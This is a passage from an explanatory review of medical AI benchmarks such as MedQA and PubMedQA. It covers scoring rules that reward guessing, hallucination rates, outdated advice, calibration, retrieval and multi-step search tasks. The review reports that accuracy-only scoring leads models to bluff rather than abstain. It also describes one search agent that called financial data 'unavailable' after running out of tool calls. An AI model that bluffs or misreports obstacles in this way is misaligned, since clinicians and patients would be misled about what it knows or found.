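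PubMedQA rewards guessing even more, because 55.2% of the answers are "yes". With a penalty of k = 1/3 point per wrong answer, a model that always said "yes" would still average 0.40 points per question. The penalty would have to exceed 1.23 points for that average to fall below zero. The "maybe" option doesn't solve the problem, because it is a judgement about the study's findings. A model that chooses it out of uncertainty gets a point only if the annotators also chose "maybe".

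In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue against this kind of scoring in general. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, which didn't include MedQA or PubMedQA, nine graded answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model in each prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for an error. This is the same rule as above, solved for the penalty. (For a 75% threshold, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) Some human exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including NEET, India's entrance exam for medical schools.

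Stating the threshold matters because how cautious a model should be depends on how its answers will be used. A doctor who wants a list of possible diagnoses may welcome a suggestion that is 30% likely to be right, but would want far more certainty about a dose. Stated thresholds also let a tester check whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises and whether its remaining answers become more accurate.

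### Questions that a model should decline

Models often answer when they should decline. In the "none of the above" tests, even large models frequently chose a wrong option when the right one was missing. GPT-5 also answered many image-based questions correctly with the images removed, and each of those answers raises its accuracy score.

Asking a model to be careful doesn't always help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

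The medical equivalent is a question about something that doesn't exist. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) includes 45 such questions in a 100-question test on orthodontics. Any detailed description of an invented entity must be unsupported, so the grader doesn't need to search the literature to check it. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, cites earlier work in which models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases.

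Neither benchmark contains questions like these. Every MedQA question has a correct option, and standard PubMedQA always supplies the relevant abstract.

### Outdated advice

A model can give an answer that was correct when much of its training text was written but no longer is. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested this in *Facts Fade Fast* using systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the research on a medical question and updates many of its reviews as new studies appear. Guideline writers rely on these reviews.

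The team collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had a change of label. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512. Eight models then answered these questions closed-book, with "not enough information" as one of the choices.

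One question is whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies. The 2014 review found that they prevented severe disease and said that the evidence strongly supported a change in practice. By 2023, the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large, high-quality trials. Mistral 24B, released in January 2025, answered that probiotics work and cited the 2014 review.

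Across the 512 questions, the models gave the outdated answer between 32.0% (OLMo 2) and 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time, with GPT-4o at 39.4%. For comparison, picking one of the three labels at random would match the old one a third of the time. Six of the eight models agreed better with the old labels than with the new ones, mostly by small margins. Caution may explain part of this difference. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a firm verdict, so a model that often says the evidence is insufficient would match many old labels without remembering any old reviews.

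Other results make outdated memory a more convincing explanation. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training cutoffs can't explain most of this drop, because all were in 2023. Vladika and colleagues also searched Dolma, OLMo 2's training data, and found that the titles of older reviews generally appeared more often. Older findings have had longer to spread across the web, so a model may learn them more firmly even when the newer review is also in its training data. But OLMo 2 had the lowest share of outdated answers, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

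MedQA can't reliably detect outdated answers because its answer key dates from 2020 or earlier. If the recommended treatment has changed since then, a model loses the point for giving the current advice instead of the old advice. PubMedQA's labels don't go out of date in the same way, because each records what one paper found.

### Rare conditions and overconfidence

A model can also have a high average score while doing very badly on one subject. Suppose that 2% of a test's questions concern rare conditions, and a model gets 41% of those right and 96% of the others. Its overall score is 94.9%, only about a point lower than if it had got 96% right on rare conditions too.

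Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, looked for such gaps with 3,000 true-or-false statements, each about a single medical fact. They took the facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database that links medical terms, and made three false versions of each true statement by swapping in another term of the same type. GPT-4o-mini accepted one of the false statements, that codeine hydrochloride is contraindicated (should not be used) in deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein.

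The three GPT models averaged 83% and the Llama 3 models 68%. Since three-quarters of the statements are false, answering "false" every time would score 75%. Giving the true and false statements equal weight is more informative, because this strategy then scores 50%. With that weighting, the GPT models average about 79% and the Llama models 58%. GPT-4o recognised only 64% of the true statements.

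Accuracy also varied by subject. It was 95% for statements about proteins and related molecules, 55% for hormones and 41% for signs and symptoms. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to rare terms, such as "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing). They found that terms in the lower-scoring categories tended to appear less often in PubMed.

Rarity is a plausible cause, but this evidence for it is fairly weak. The comparison covers only the five best and five worst categories. One of the terms described as uncommon is asterixis, a flapping tremor that medical students learn as a sign of liver failure. Answering "false" every time would also score so much higher than 41% that some of the statements may be faulty. The team checked its false statements only against the facts it had extracted, so swapping in a term could have produced a true statement that wasn't among them.

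Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect models to get rare facts wrong. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other knowledge. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions after its initial training. This result applies only partly to medical facts, which are less arbitrary. A drug's effects, for example, often resemble those of related drugs.

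Gaps in knowledge are less dangerous if the model's confidence reflects them. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Li and colleagues tested this by sorting the models' probabilities into 20 equal bands and comparing the average probability in each band with the actual share of positive cases. The small general models were overconfident in some bands and underconfident in others. Among the medical models, Meditron-7B was overconfident at probabilities between about 40% and 80%, while MeLLaMA-13B was better calibrated.

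Poor calibration would undermine a scoring rule that penalises errors. Under the k = 3 rule, a model that assigns 80% confidence to an answer should give it. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, each one loses 0.6 points on average (0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6). This overconfidence would be visible in the penalised score, whereas the model would still score 60% on ordinary accuracy.

Most of the models in this study were small, and all are now old. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% right on the German exam questions that students found hardest, so the best current models would probably answer questions about rare conditions far more accurately than the models in this study did.

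### Invented detail in free text

A model taking MedQA has to choose an option, and it may write several paragraphs of reasoning first. Doctors and patients read the whole answer, but an invented symptom or study in that reasoning doesn't affect the score if the final choice is right.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined 1,469 responses in which a model gave advice on clinical notes from primary care in Africa. Evaluators judged that 83% of the responses fully addressed the patient's problems and another 14% mostly did. They found hallucinated content, defined as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information, in 50 responses (3.4%, confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%).

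The evaluators' comments explained 30 of the 50 cases. In 14, the model misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". In eight, it contradicted the notes, for example by saying a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes didn't mention hydration. In the other eight, it misinterpreted a measurement. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, where the altitude of about 1,800 metres makes slightly lower readings normal.

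MedQA's questions are unlikely to reveal such mistakes, because exam writers spell out the relevant findings and don't use abbreviations used only at one clinic. PubMedQA requires a model to read a supplied text accurately, but it scores only the final answer of yes, no or maybe.

Hallucination rates in other studies vary widely. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (2026) reports hallucinations in 16 of 120 answers (13.3%), measured on a clinician-rated scale. Nine of DeepSeek-V3.2's 24 answers contained a hallucination. None of GPT-5.4 Thinking's 24 did, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Seven of the 120 answers posed a safety risk, which the assessors rated as low in every case.

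These percentages can't be averaged into a general hallucination rate for medicine. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a November 2026 review, did not pool its results because the definitions, models and settings differed too much. Only five of its 21 sources were empirical studies. In the Alzheimer's review, only two of the 11 studies had measured hallucination or error rates.

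The rate is also a poor measure of likely harm. Allaf and Ozcan point out that a count gives equal weight to a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol, although a clinician would act on them very differently. They therefore sorted errors by severity as well as type.

### Memory as the cause, retrieval as the cure

A model is more likely to invent something when the knowledge stored in its parameters runs out, and a search can supply the missing fact or a newer one. This partly supports the popular view that models hallucinate because they answer from memory, and that giving them documents solves the problem.

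Vladika and colleagues tried a simple form of retrieval on their 512 changed questions, adding the abstract of the first PubMed result to the prompt. They measured performance with F1, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a label and what share of that label's cases it finds. All five models improved, by 3 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, but the best score was only 42.2. A single search result may be an unrelated paper or the outdated review, so better retrieval could probably raise scores further.

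Retrieval helped much more in Li and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from about 85% to 96.5%, and the share of true statements it recognised rose from 64% to 99%. But the system searched the same collection of facts that the team had used to make the questions, so this is close to a best case. The overall accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, fell from 56% to 34.5% with retrieval. With documents in its prompt, it accepted 96% of the true statements but rejected only 14% of the false ones.

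Giving a model documents also doesn't stop it from misreading them. The African system contradicted clinical notes that were already in its input. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in long conversations about law, research, medical guidelines and coding, and required citations for factual claims. Even the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. The questions were deliberately hard and the figure covers all four subjects, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary medical use.

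*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, compared general models with clinical search tools and also had blinded clinicians flag hallucinations. It found no significant difference between the systems in hallucinations (P = 0.42) or harmful content (P = 0.55). The test covered six systems, including Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

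This doesn't show that the rates were equal, because 100 questions are too few to compare rare events. If one system hallucinated in 2% of its answers, another system's rate would have to be about 11% for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a clinical tool had halved the rate from 4% to 2%, the study would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,100 answers per system. Having three clinicians rate each answer makes the individual flags more trustworthy but doesn't increase the number of answers being compared.

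The raters' written comments contain even fewer cases. At a reviewer's request, Vishwanath and colleagues sorted 101 optional notes on low-scoring answers by type of error. Four notes mentioned a hallucination or unsupported claim (two for OpenEvidence, one for UpToDate and one for GPT-5.2), while 55 mentioned incomplete content and 33 mentioned the omission of information important for safety. The team cautioned that it had devised these categories after the fact, but the notes suggest that omissions deserve at least as much attention as invented claims.

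A small blinded study of cancer treatment advice had similarly mixed results. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (2025), the specialised tools HopeAI and Myelo each had a hallucination rate of 5.3% over 50 scenarios, while three general models ranged from 3.3% to 10.0%. As with accuracy, even a larger sample wouldn't have isolated the effect of retrieval, because the general models also had search switched on.

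Kalai and colleagues note that even when a model can use retrieval, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

### Whether chasing the score makes models worse

MedQA and PubMedQA scores don't measure these risks. Their scoring gives no credit for abstaining and ignores invented details in the explanation, and separate tests have found models with each of the faults described here. There is only indirect evidence on whether developers make these faults worse by training for high scores.

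Kalai and colleagues prove that a model never gains by abstaining on a test that scores answers only as right or wrong. They argue that developers who optimise for such tests will therefore produce models that bluff, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

Rewards can change how often a model abstains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that gave Qwen3-8B full reward for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 27.5% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Over the whole test, wrong answers fell from about half to 28%, but correct answers also fell, from about 49% to 44%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy across all questions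 would rank the retrained model lower.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it varied the reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

These experiments make the concern about optimising for scores more credible, but they weren't about medicine, and they applied the reward directly during training. Using MedQA only to choose between finished models exerts much weaker pressure. Progress in general ability may also outweigh the effect. In one study covered by the Alzheimer's review, GPT-4 invented three scores on a cognitive test, while the weaker LLaMA-2 invented 27. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on medical questions, one rewarded for accuracy alone and the other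 penalised for wrong answers. Clinicians would then check both models' free-text advice without knowing which model wrote it.

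## Questions whose answers are outside the training data

Test designers can make a test like MedQA depend on retrieval by keeping the question format but having each question require a fact that the model cannot have learned. The model must then find the fact or guess, so retrieval has the most room to raise the score.

Basing PubMedQA on new facts would not be enough to make it test retrieval, because the standard version would still supply the abstract and PubMedQA* would still use the article's title as the question.

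Researchers have used four sources of unfamiliar facts.

| Deciding fact | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | A fictional drug treats a fictional disease | Little clinical realism |
| Recent | Regulators approved a drug after the training cutoff | Newer models learn it |
| Private | A particular bacterium grew in one patient's last urine culture | Outsiders can't freely check it |
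| Altered | A real drug activates the protein it normally blocks | The right answer can be debatable |

### The same system on known and invented facts

*Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested one retrieval system on both familiar and invented facts. The system searched a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. For MedQA, it searched PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes.

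They consulted the graph in two ways. The simpler method found the entries closest to the question and pasted their immediate links into the prompt. In the more elaborate method, GPT-4.1 picked out the drugs and diseases in the question, then wrote and ran a database query, retrying up to twice if the query failed or returned nothing. One of four OpenAI models then answered the question using the results.

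For the second test, they generated a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms with random names, and wrote multiple-choice questions from it.

| Model | MedQA, closed-book | MedQA, simple lookup | MedQA, written queries | Invented facts, closed-book | Invented facts, written queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
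| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

On MedQA, adding the graph never changed a model's score by more than 3.4 points, which is about five questions and within the margin of error. On questions about the invented facts, all four models could only guess without the graph but answered almost every question correctly with it.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the public graph didn't help because the models already knew what was in it. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, but less so for GPT-4.1-nano, which got 29% of the MedQA questions wrong. If the written queries made 2% of its right answers wrong, they corrected only about a tenth of its wrong ones. The remaining errors either didn't come from missing facts or came from facts the graph didn't supply. PrimeKG links drugs to diseases, whereas many MedQA questions ask what a doctor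 should do next. The written queries returned results 82% of the time, but those results weren't necessarily useful. MedVRAG, the system that searched pages of biomedical articles, gained 8 points on MedQA from almost the same starting score as GPT-4.1-nano. So public knowledge can still help a mid-range model on MedQA, even if this graph didn't.

A third test used one graph containing 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease and 80 invented ones. On the textbook facts, every model scored 100% with or without the graph. On the invented facts, the models scored between 22.5% and 32.5% alone and 100% with the graph. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because the two sets of questions differ mainly in whether the model could know the answer without the graph. However, the graph couldn't have improved the scores on the textbook facts, which were already 100% without it. Those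 scores do show that the graph didn't cause the models to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

The perfect scores are also weak evidence of how well the system would search in practice, because the researchers built the questions to be answerable from the graph. A program with no language model also got 100% on both kinds of fact by running a prewritten lookup and matching the result to an option. Testing whether a system can find evidence through several dependent searches requires a different kind of task.

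The benefit also did not depend on using a graph. In a further test, 40 invented facts appeared only in written documents. Accuracy was 20% without the documents and 100% with them, whether the researchers pasted the relevant passage into the prompt or the system first copied the facts into a graph. The graph version needed half as many language model calls because it could reuse each extracted fact for a second question.

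The authors have a stake in the result, since their email addresses are at samyama.ai and the database they tested is called samyama-graph. Their failure to improve MedQA scores is more credible because it runs against their interest, but their advice to use such systems on private and recent data calls for more caution. They acknowledge that they haven't yet shown the effect on a real private clinical graph.

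The test used 150 to 200 MedQA questions per model, too few to rule out a real gain of a few points. In an earlier pilot with eight questions, retrieval appeared to help the weakest model by 25 points (two questions) and hurt the strongest by 12.5 (one question), but this pattern disappeared in the larger test. Sample size matters much less for the invented facts, because the gain there averaged 76.6 points over three newly generated graphs.

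Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also add a comparison missing from the dispute over clinical search tools. They reran GPT-5.2 on a matching set of 500 MedQA questions and got 90.0%, compared with the 94.2% that Vishwanath and colleagues reported. Turning on web search didn't close the gap, which supports the view that search adds very little to a strong model's MedQA score.

### New drugs that the models could still identify

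Invented drugs are unlike the drugs doctors prescribe, so Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested the models on real ones. They used 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the tested models were released. Each question asked which drug treats a given condition, with other recent drugs as the wrong options. The models got about 84% right without any documents, when they should have been guessing.

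Drug names explain much of this. Under the international naming system, part of a drug's generic name usually shows its class. A model can identify a drug ending in "-penem" as an antibiotic and match it to a urinary tract infection, even if it has never encountered that drug. Names ending in "-drostat" pointed to high blood pressure and those ending in "-trelvir" to COVID-19. One drug's name included copper, which pointed to Menkes disease, a disorder of copper metabolism.

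The models reliably failed on only one of the 13, where the answer was pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer called blastic plasmacytoid dendritic cell neoplasm. They chose it in one of 12 attempts, while a direct lookup in the graph found it.

The models also matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, about 83% of the time, although the name gives no obvious hint. The paper counts this as inference too, but the models may have read about the drug in training. A medicine approved in 2026 has usually been in clinical trials for years, and the trial reports and company announcements name the disease, so the link between drug and disease was probably public before the approval.

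A fact's date therefore doesn't show whether a model can answer a question about it. The authors' revised rule is that retrieval helps to the extent that a fact is neither in the training data nor something the model can work out.

### Why every question needs a closed-book check

Invented facts can also leak. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) made up an organ called the Glianorex. A physician outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote exam questions from it, 488 in total. The researchers tested language models on the questions without giving them the textbooks.

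Nobody could have known the answers, and two physicians who tried 100 of the questions each scored 27%, about what guessing would give. The models averaged 64%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70%, and still scored 46.5% when given only the answer options.

The model's written reasoning shows that its methods included applying what is true of real autoimmune diseases to the fictional one, and favouring options that sounded more specific or more like a typical exam answer. The models may also have had an advantage because other language models wrote the questions and may have phrased the correct options in wording to which language models assign a high probability. Whatever the cause, a retrieval system that scored 90% on these questions would owe much of its score to guessing well. The random names and simple links in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's graph gave models far fewer clues, which is why their models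 stayed near 25%.

Benchmark developers should run every question closed-book before using it to test retrieval, ideally with several models and with the options in different orders. One correct answer may be a lucky guess, but three models choosing independently at random among four options would all be right on only about one question in 64. If all three answer a question correctly, they have probably memorised the answer or can infer it, and developers should remove the question.

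The closed-book score for the whole set can also help show whether answers have leaked. Guessing on 80 four-option questions gives an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of 4.8 points. The highest closed-book score on the invented half of the mixed test was 32.5%, only about one and a half standard errors above chance, which is not clear evidence of a leak. The Glianorex scores are far outside the range expected from guessing.

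### Recent cases and recent papers

Several benchmarks now renew their questions so that models can't have trained on them. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. It had 2,756 cases at publication. A program turns each physician's reply into a checklist, and a model's score is the share of available points its free-text answer earns. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 39.2%.

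Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored up to 4 points lower on cases posted after their training cutoff than on the full set. Yan and colleagues take this to confirm that contamination is a widespread risk. The lower scores are consistent with contamination, but the newer cases may also have been harder.

For cases from January 2026, the team tested six models with and without retrieval.

| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Lift |
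|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36.8% | 37.2% | +0.3 |
| Baichuan M3 | 24.5% | 25.2% | +0.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 24.2% | 27.4% | +3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.2% | 24.2% | +0.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.2% | 20.5% | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.7% | 15.5% | +6.8 |

These gains are far smaller than the gains on invented drugs, even though the scores left ample room to improve, most likely because a new case rarely depends on a new fact. Answering a patient who posts about chest pain in January 2026 mostly requires medical knowledge that has been in textbooks for years. The team's review of the lowest-scoring answers supports this explanation. The leading models' most common error was failing to fit their advice to the particular patient, which accounted for 35% to 48% of errors, while gaps in knowledge were rare. New cases therefore guard well against memorised questions but are a weak test of retrieval.

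Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) build the questions in *LiveClin* from newly published case reports and plan to replace them twice a year. In their pilot study, GPT-5 scored 45.0% on cases from before its training cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. This drop is much larger than the one on the German licensing exams. Case reports that anyone can read online may be easier to memorise than exam questions with restricted access, so some of the earlier cases may have been in GPT-5's training data.

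Research papers are a better source of new facts. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate questions from recent preprints, including 1,040 on bioinformatics. Without documents, models scored between 23% and 40% on these. Ordinary text retrieval raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 39.9% to 48.6% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 22.8% to 52.2%. The best result, 75.9%, came from EvoReasoner, which combines text with a knowledge graph. The questions may favour EvoReasoner because it uses the same line of graph-building work as the benchmark.

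The closed-book scores are again higher than expected from models with no relevant knowledge, because most of these questions have no options to guess from. Some answers must be older or easier to predict than the papers' dates suggest.

Lin and colleagues also show how quickly questions about recent facts can stop being new to models. They gave three Alibaba models questions about sport, written in March 2024, without documents. Qwen2-72B, with a cutoff in June 2023, got 16.2% right, and Qwen3-32B, with a cutoff in mid-2024, got 32.7%. On facts that change often, the score rose from 3.8% to 27.4%. Much of that improvement probably came from later training data, because the models' general abilities had improved far less. Testers therefore have to repeat a closed-book check for each new model.

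### Altering known facts

Another approach is to change something a model has learned. Mohan and Karaletsos (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, started from a database that describes how drugs work as chains of cause and effect. A drug might block a protein, which slows a process, which relieves a disease. They altered these chains in three ways, producing 6,000 questions:

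- Adding a link can connect a drug to a disease it doesn't normally treat.
- Deleting a link can break the chain, so the drug should stop working.
- Inverting a link turns "decreases" into "increases" or the reverse, so the drug may do harm.

Half of the questions are controls, in which the change has no effect on the treatment or makes the new chain harmful. They detect models that respond to the wording without following the chain. Each prompt presents the change as something doctors have observed in unusual patients taking an experimental drug, so that it doesn't contradict ordinary biology.

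For example, the antibiotic ceftriaxone normally reduces the activity of a bacterial protein called PBP2. In one question, the drug instead increases that activity in a group of patients, and the task is to decide whether it would still work. The expected answer is that it would fail or do harm. OpenAI's o4-mini answered that the drug was only partly blocked, on the grounds that a higher dose might make up the difference.

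The researchers ran the questions with the normal mechanism in the prompt ("closed world") and without it ("open world"). These names are confusing here because the "open world" setting is the closed-book one.

| Model | Mechanism recalled | Mechanism supplied | Recalled, change near the drug | Recalled, change deeper in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 86% | 76% | 45% |
| o3 | 71% | 95% | 83% | 59% |
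| o3-mini | 63% | 92% | 76% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 97% | 89% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 94% | 88% | 66% |

Supplying the mechanism added 17 to 29 points, a rough guide to how much a perfect search could add. Models did much worse when the change was in the middle of the chain, because they had to connect it to the drug themselves.

The lowest scores are partly due to the answer key. When a deleted link was deep in the chain, o4-mini chose the expected answer, "fully blocked", only 23% of the time. It often chose "partially blocked" instead, and sometimes it was right, because the drug had a second route to the disease that the database omitted. Counting "partially blocked" as correct raises o4-mini's score on these questions to 83%. The authors think the true score is between the two.

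The prompt always includes the altered fact, so these questions don't test whether a model can retrieve it. The model has to recall only ordinary pharmacology, which is in its training data. The dataset is therefore better evidence of whether a model can reason from a surprising fact than of whether it can find one.

Altered questions may also need no documents. Lin and colleagues included 59 in their bioinformatics set that ask how a conclusion would change if, for example, one method replaced another. A sensible general answer was often enough for these. Qwen2.5-72B got 83% of them right by reasoning step by step without documents, but only 41% with ordinary text retrieval.

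Altering a question can even make it unclear what a good answer is. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes a dataset built from 284 questions that compare treatments, each with real evidence from clinical trials. The researchers replaced the treatment's name with a nonsense word, another medical term, a non-medical term or the name of something toxic. If the trials now appear to show that a poison helps patients, a model can report that finding faithfully or object that something is wrong. The designers need to decide whether they are testing reading, which would favour the faithful report, or safety, which would favour the objection.

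### Questions about one patient's record

A patient's medical record is perhaps the most useful source of facts outside the training data, because it is private, specific and important to get right. The training data may cover how doctors usually treat a urinary infection, but not which bacterium infected a particular patient last spring.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, called BRIE, built at Stanford from 63,878 clinical notes on 68 patients, with identifying details replaced. It simulates the task of a doctor who is admitting a patient to hospital and needs to know the patient's history.

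The questions come from an automatic process:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracts dated facts from all the notes written before the admission and removes duplicates.
2. The same model reads these facts alongside the doctor's admission note and writes questions that would matter for this admission. The answers may use only the earlier facts.
3. The model keeps ten of its 15 draft questions for each patient, favouring relevance and variety.

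Fifteen physicians then reviewed the results, with two checking each question. They judged 84% of the 675 questions clinically relevant and 92% of the answers consistent with the patient's chart. After filtering, 508 questions remained.

Nine models answered in free text, each under up to five set-ups. Two set-ups filled the prompt with the patient's most recent notes. Two others selected passages with a search step, by matching words or by similarity of meaning. In the fifth, only the two Claude models were used, and they searched the notes themselves with a keyword tool.

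The main measure is fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. A reference answer typically lists five facts, so a model that gives four of them has a recall of 0.8. Average recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest.

The models rarely invented facts. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in their answers. Omissions are harder for a doctor to notice, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. When asked about the history of pancreatitis in a patient with abdominal pain, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the alcohol-related episodes from 2020 and May 2022 but left out two later admissions at which a key blood test was normal. This omission could have misled the doctor about the cause.

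Recall was 0.10 to 0.20 lower, depending on the set-up, when the answer required combining information from several visits. Search by meaning matched or beat filling the prompt with recent notes, while processing 69% less text. Letting Claude Opus 4.7 search for itself lowered its recall by 0.08, though a better search tool might have changed that.

Some of the shortfall in recall reflects differences of opinion about what an answer should include. When physicians approved alternative answers to a sample of the questions and each response was compared with whichever answer fitted it best, average recall rose by 0.12. All five set-ups included at least some of the notes, so the study gives no closed-book score. That score would probably be low but not zero, since a model could guess that a patient with type 2 diabetes takes metformin.

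To test whether the question set could be renewed, the team ran the same process on 100 patients admitted in 2026 and produced 1,000 new questions without clinician review. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 0.70 recall on these, compared with 0.73 on the original set. The new questions were therefore about as hard, but not necessarily as good. If the generator performed as it had before, about one in six would not be clinically relevant.

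### The cost of keeping facts unknown

Invented facts are the easiest to replace once a question set has been published and become available for training. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru can generate a new set by changing one number in their program, and anyone can check the answers. However, a fictional drug with a single clear link to a fictional disease involves none of the conflicting studies or vague notes that make medical searches hard. Such tests are good for checking whether a system uses what it finds, but a perfect score isn't evidence that the system is ready for use in a hospital.

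Recent facts are real, but people have to keep replacing and checking them. For the current edition of their benchmark, Wang and colleagues employed 239 physicians for 1,772 hours, at a cost of about $42,000. If each twice-yearly update needs as much checking, it will cost about the same. Scores from different editions also can't be compared directly, because one edition may be harder than another.

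Tests on private records are the closest to real use and the hardest for outsiders to verify. When a company reports excellent results on a hospital's files, readers have to trust questions, answers and marking that they can't inspect. Cahoon and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing their code and offering the de-identified notes to researchers who sign a data agreement and complete ethics training. However, they have tested their method only on Stanford's records, and other hospitals write notes differently. Another hospital could test both the generator and the scores by running the published code on its own patients' records, without sharing them.

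## Tasks that can only be done with search and databases

Test designers can also make a test depend on retrieval by asking for facts that few models will have memorised and that take several look-ups to find, such as a clinical trial's registration number, a gene's position on a chromosome or the date a drug's patent expires. Unlike invented or private facts, these are public and often years old, so they may well be in the training data. The designers assume that the facts are too obscure, or the chain linking them too long, for a model to answer from memory.

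A model that has learned the relevant medicine can work through every step of a MedQA question from memory, and PubMedQA* only requires finding one particular paper. In a task built as a chain of look-ups, the model needs the result of the first search before it can write the second query.

### One question, five look-ups

*MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that starts with a trial's registration number, NCT00974311. The agent (a model that can search and use tools over many steps) has to identify the more effective treatment in the trial and find its ingredient starting with "E". It then has to find the company that most recently won approval for that drug from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), up to December 2024. If the company is listed on a US stock market, the answer is its ticker symbol and its opening share price on the day of the approval.

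| What the agent looks up | What it should find | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The trial number, in a trial registry | A trial of enzalutamide against placebo in advanced prostate cancer | The trial's title uses the drug's development code, MDV3100, which doesn't start with "E" |
| The trial's results | Patients lived longer on enzalutamide | The agent opens a paper about another trial of the same drug |
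| Enzalutamide, in the FDA's Orange Book of approved drugs | A company and an approval date for each product | The agent takes the first approval, from 2012, instead of the latest |
| The company's stock market listing | A ticker symbol | The Orange Book names a subsidiary, but the shares trade under the parent company's name |
| The share price on the approval date | A price | The agent has no tool calls left |

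One of the agents tested failed at the last step. It used up its tool calls confirming the trial and checking news reports, then answered that the financial data was unavailable. On a related question about when enzalutamide's FDA exclusivity (a period of protection from competing products) would end, the agent relied on press releases instead of the Orange Book, and either gave the original approval date or said there was no data. The approval date is an especially awkward error because it is a real date for the right drug and looks reasonable.

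Small error rates add up quickly over a chain of look-ups. If an agent gets each look-up right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five in a row right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To get all five right 90% of the time, it would need about 98% accuracy on each. A good agent can do better by noticing that a later result makes no sense and going back.

### MedBrowseComp

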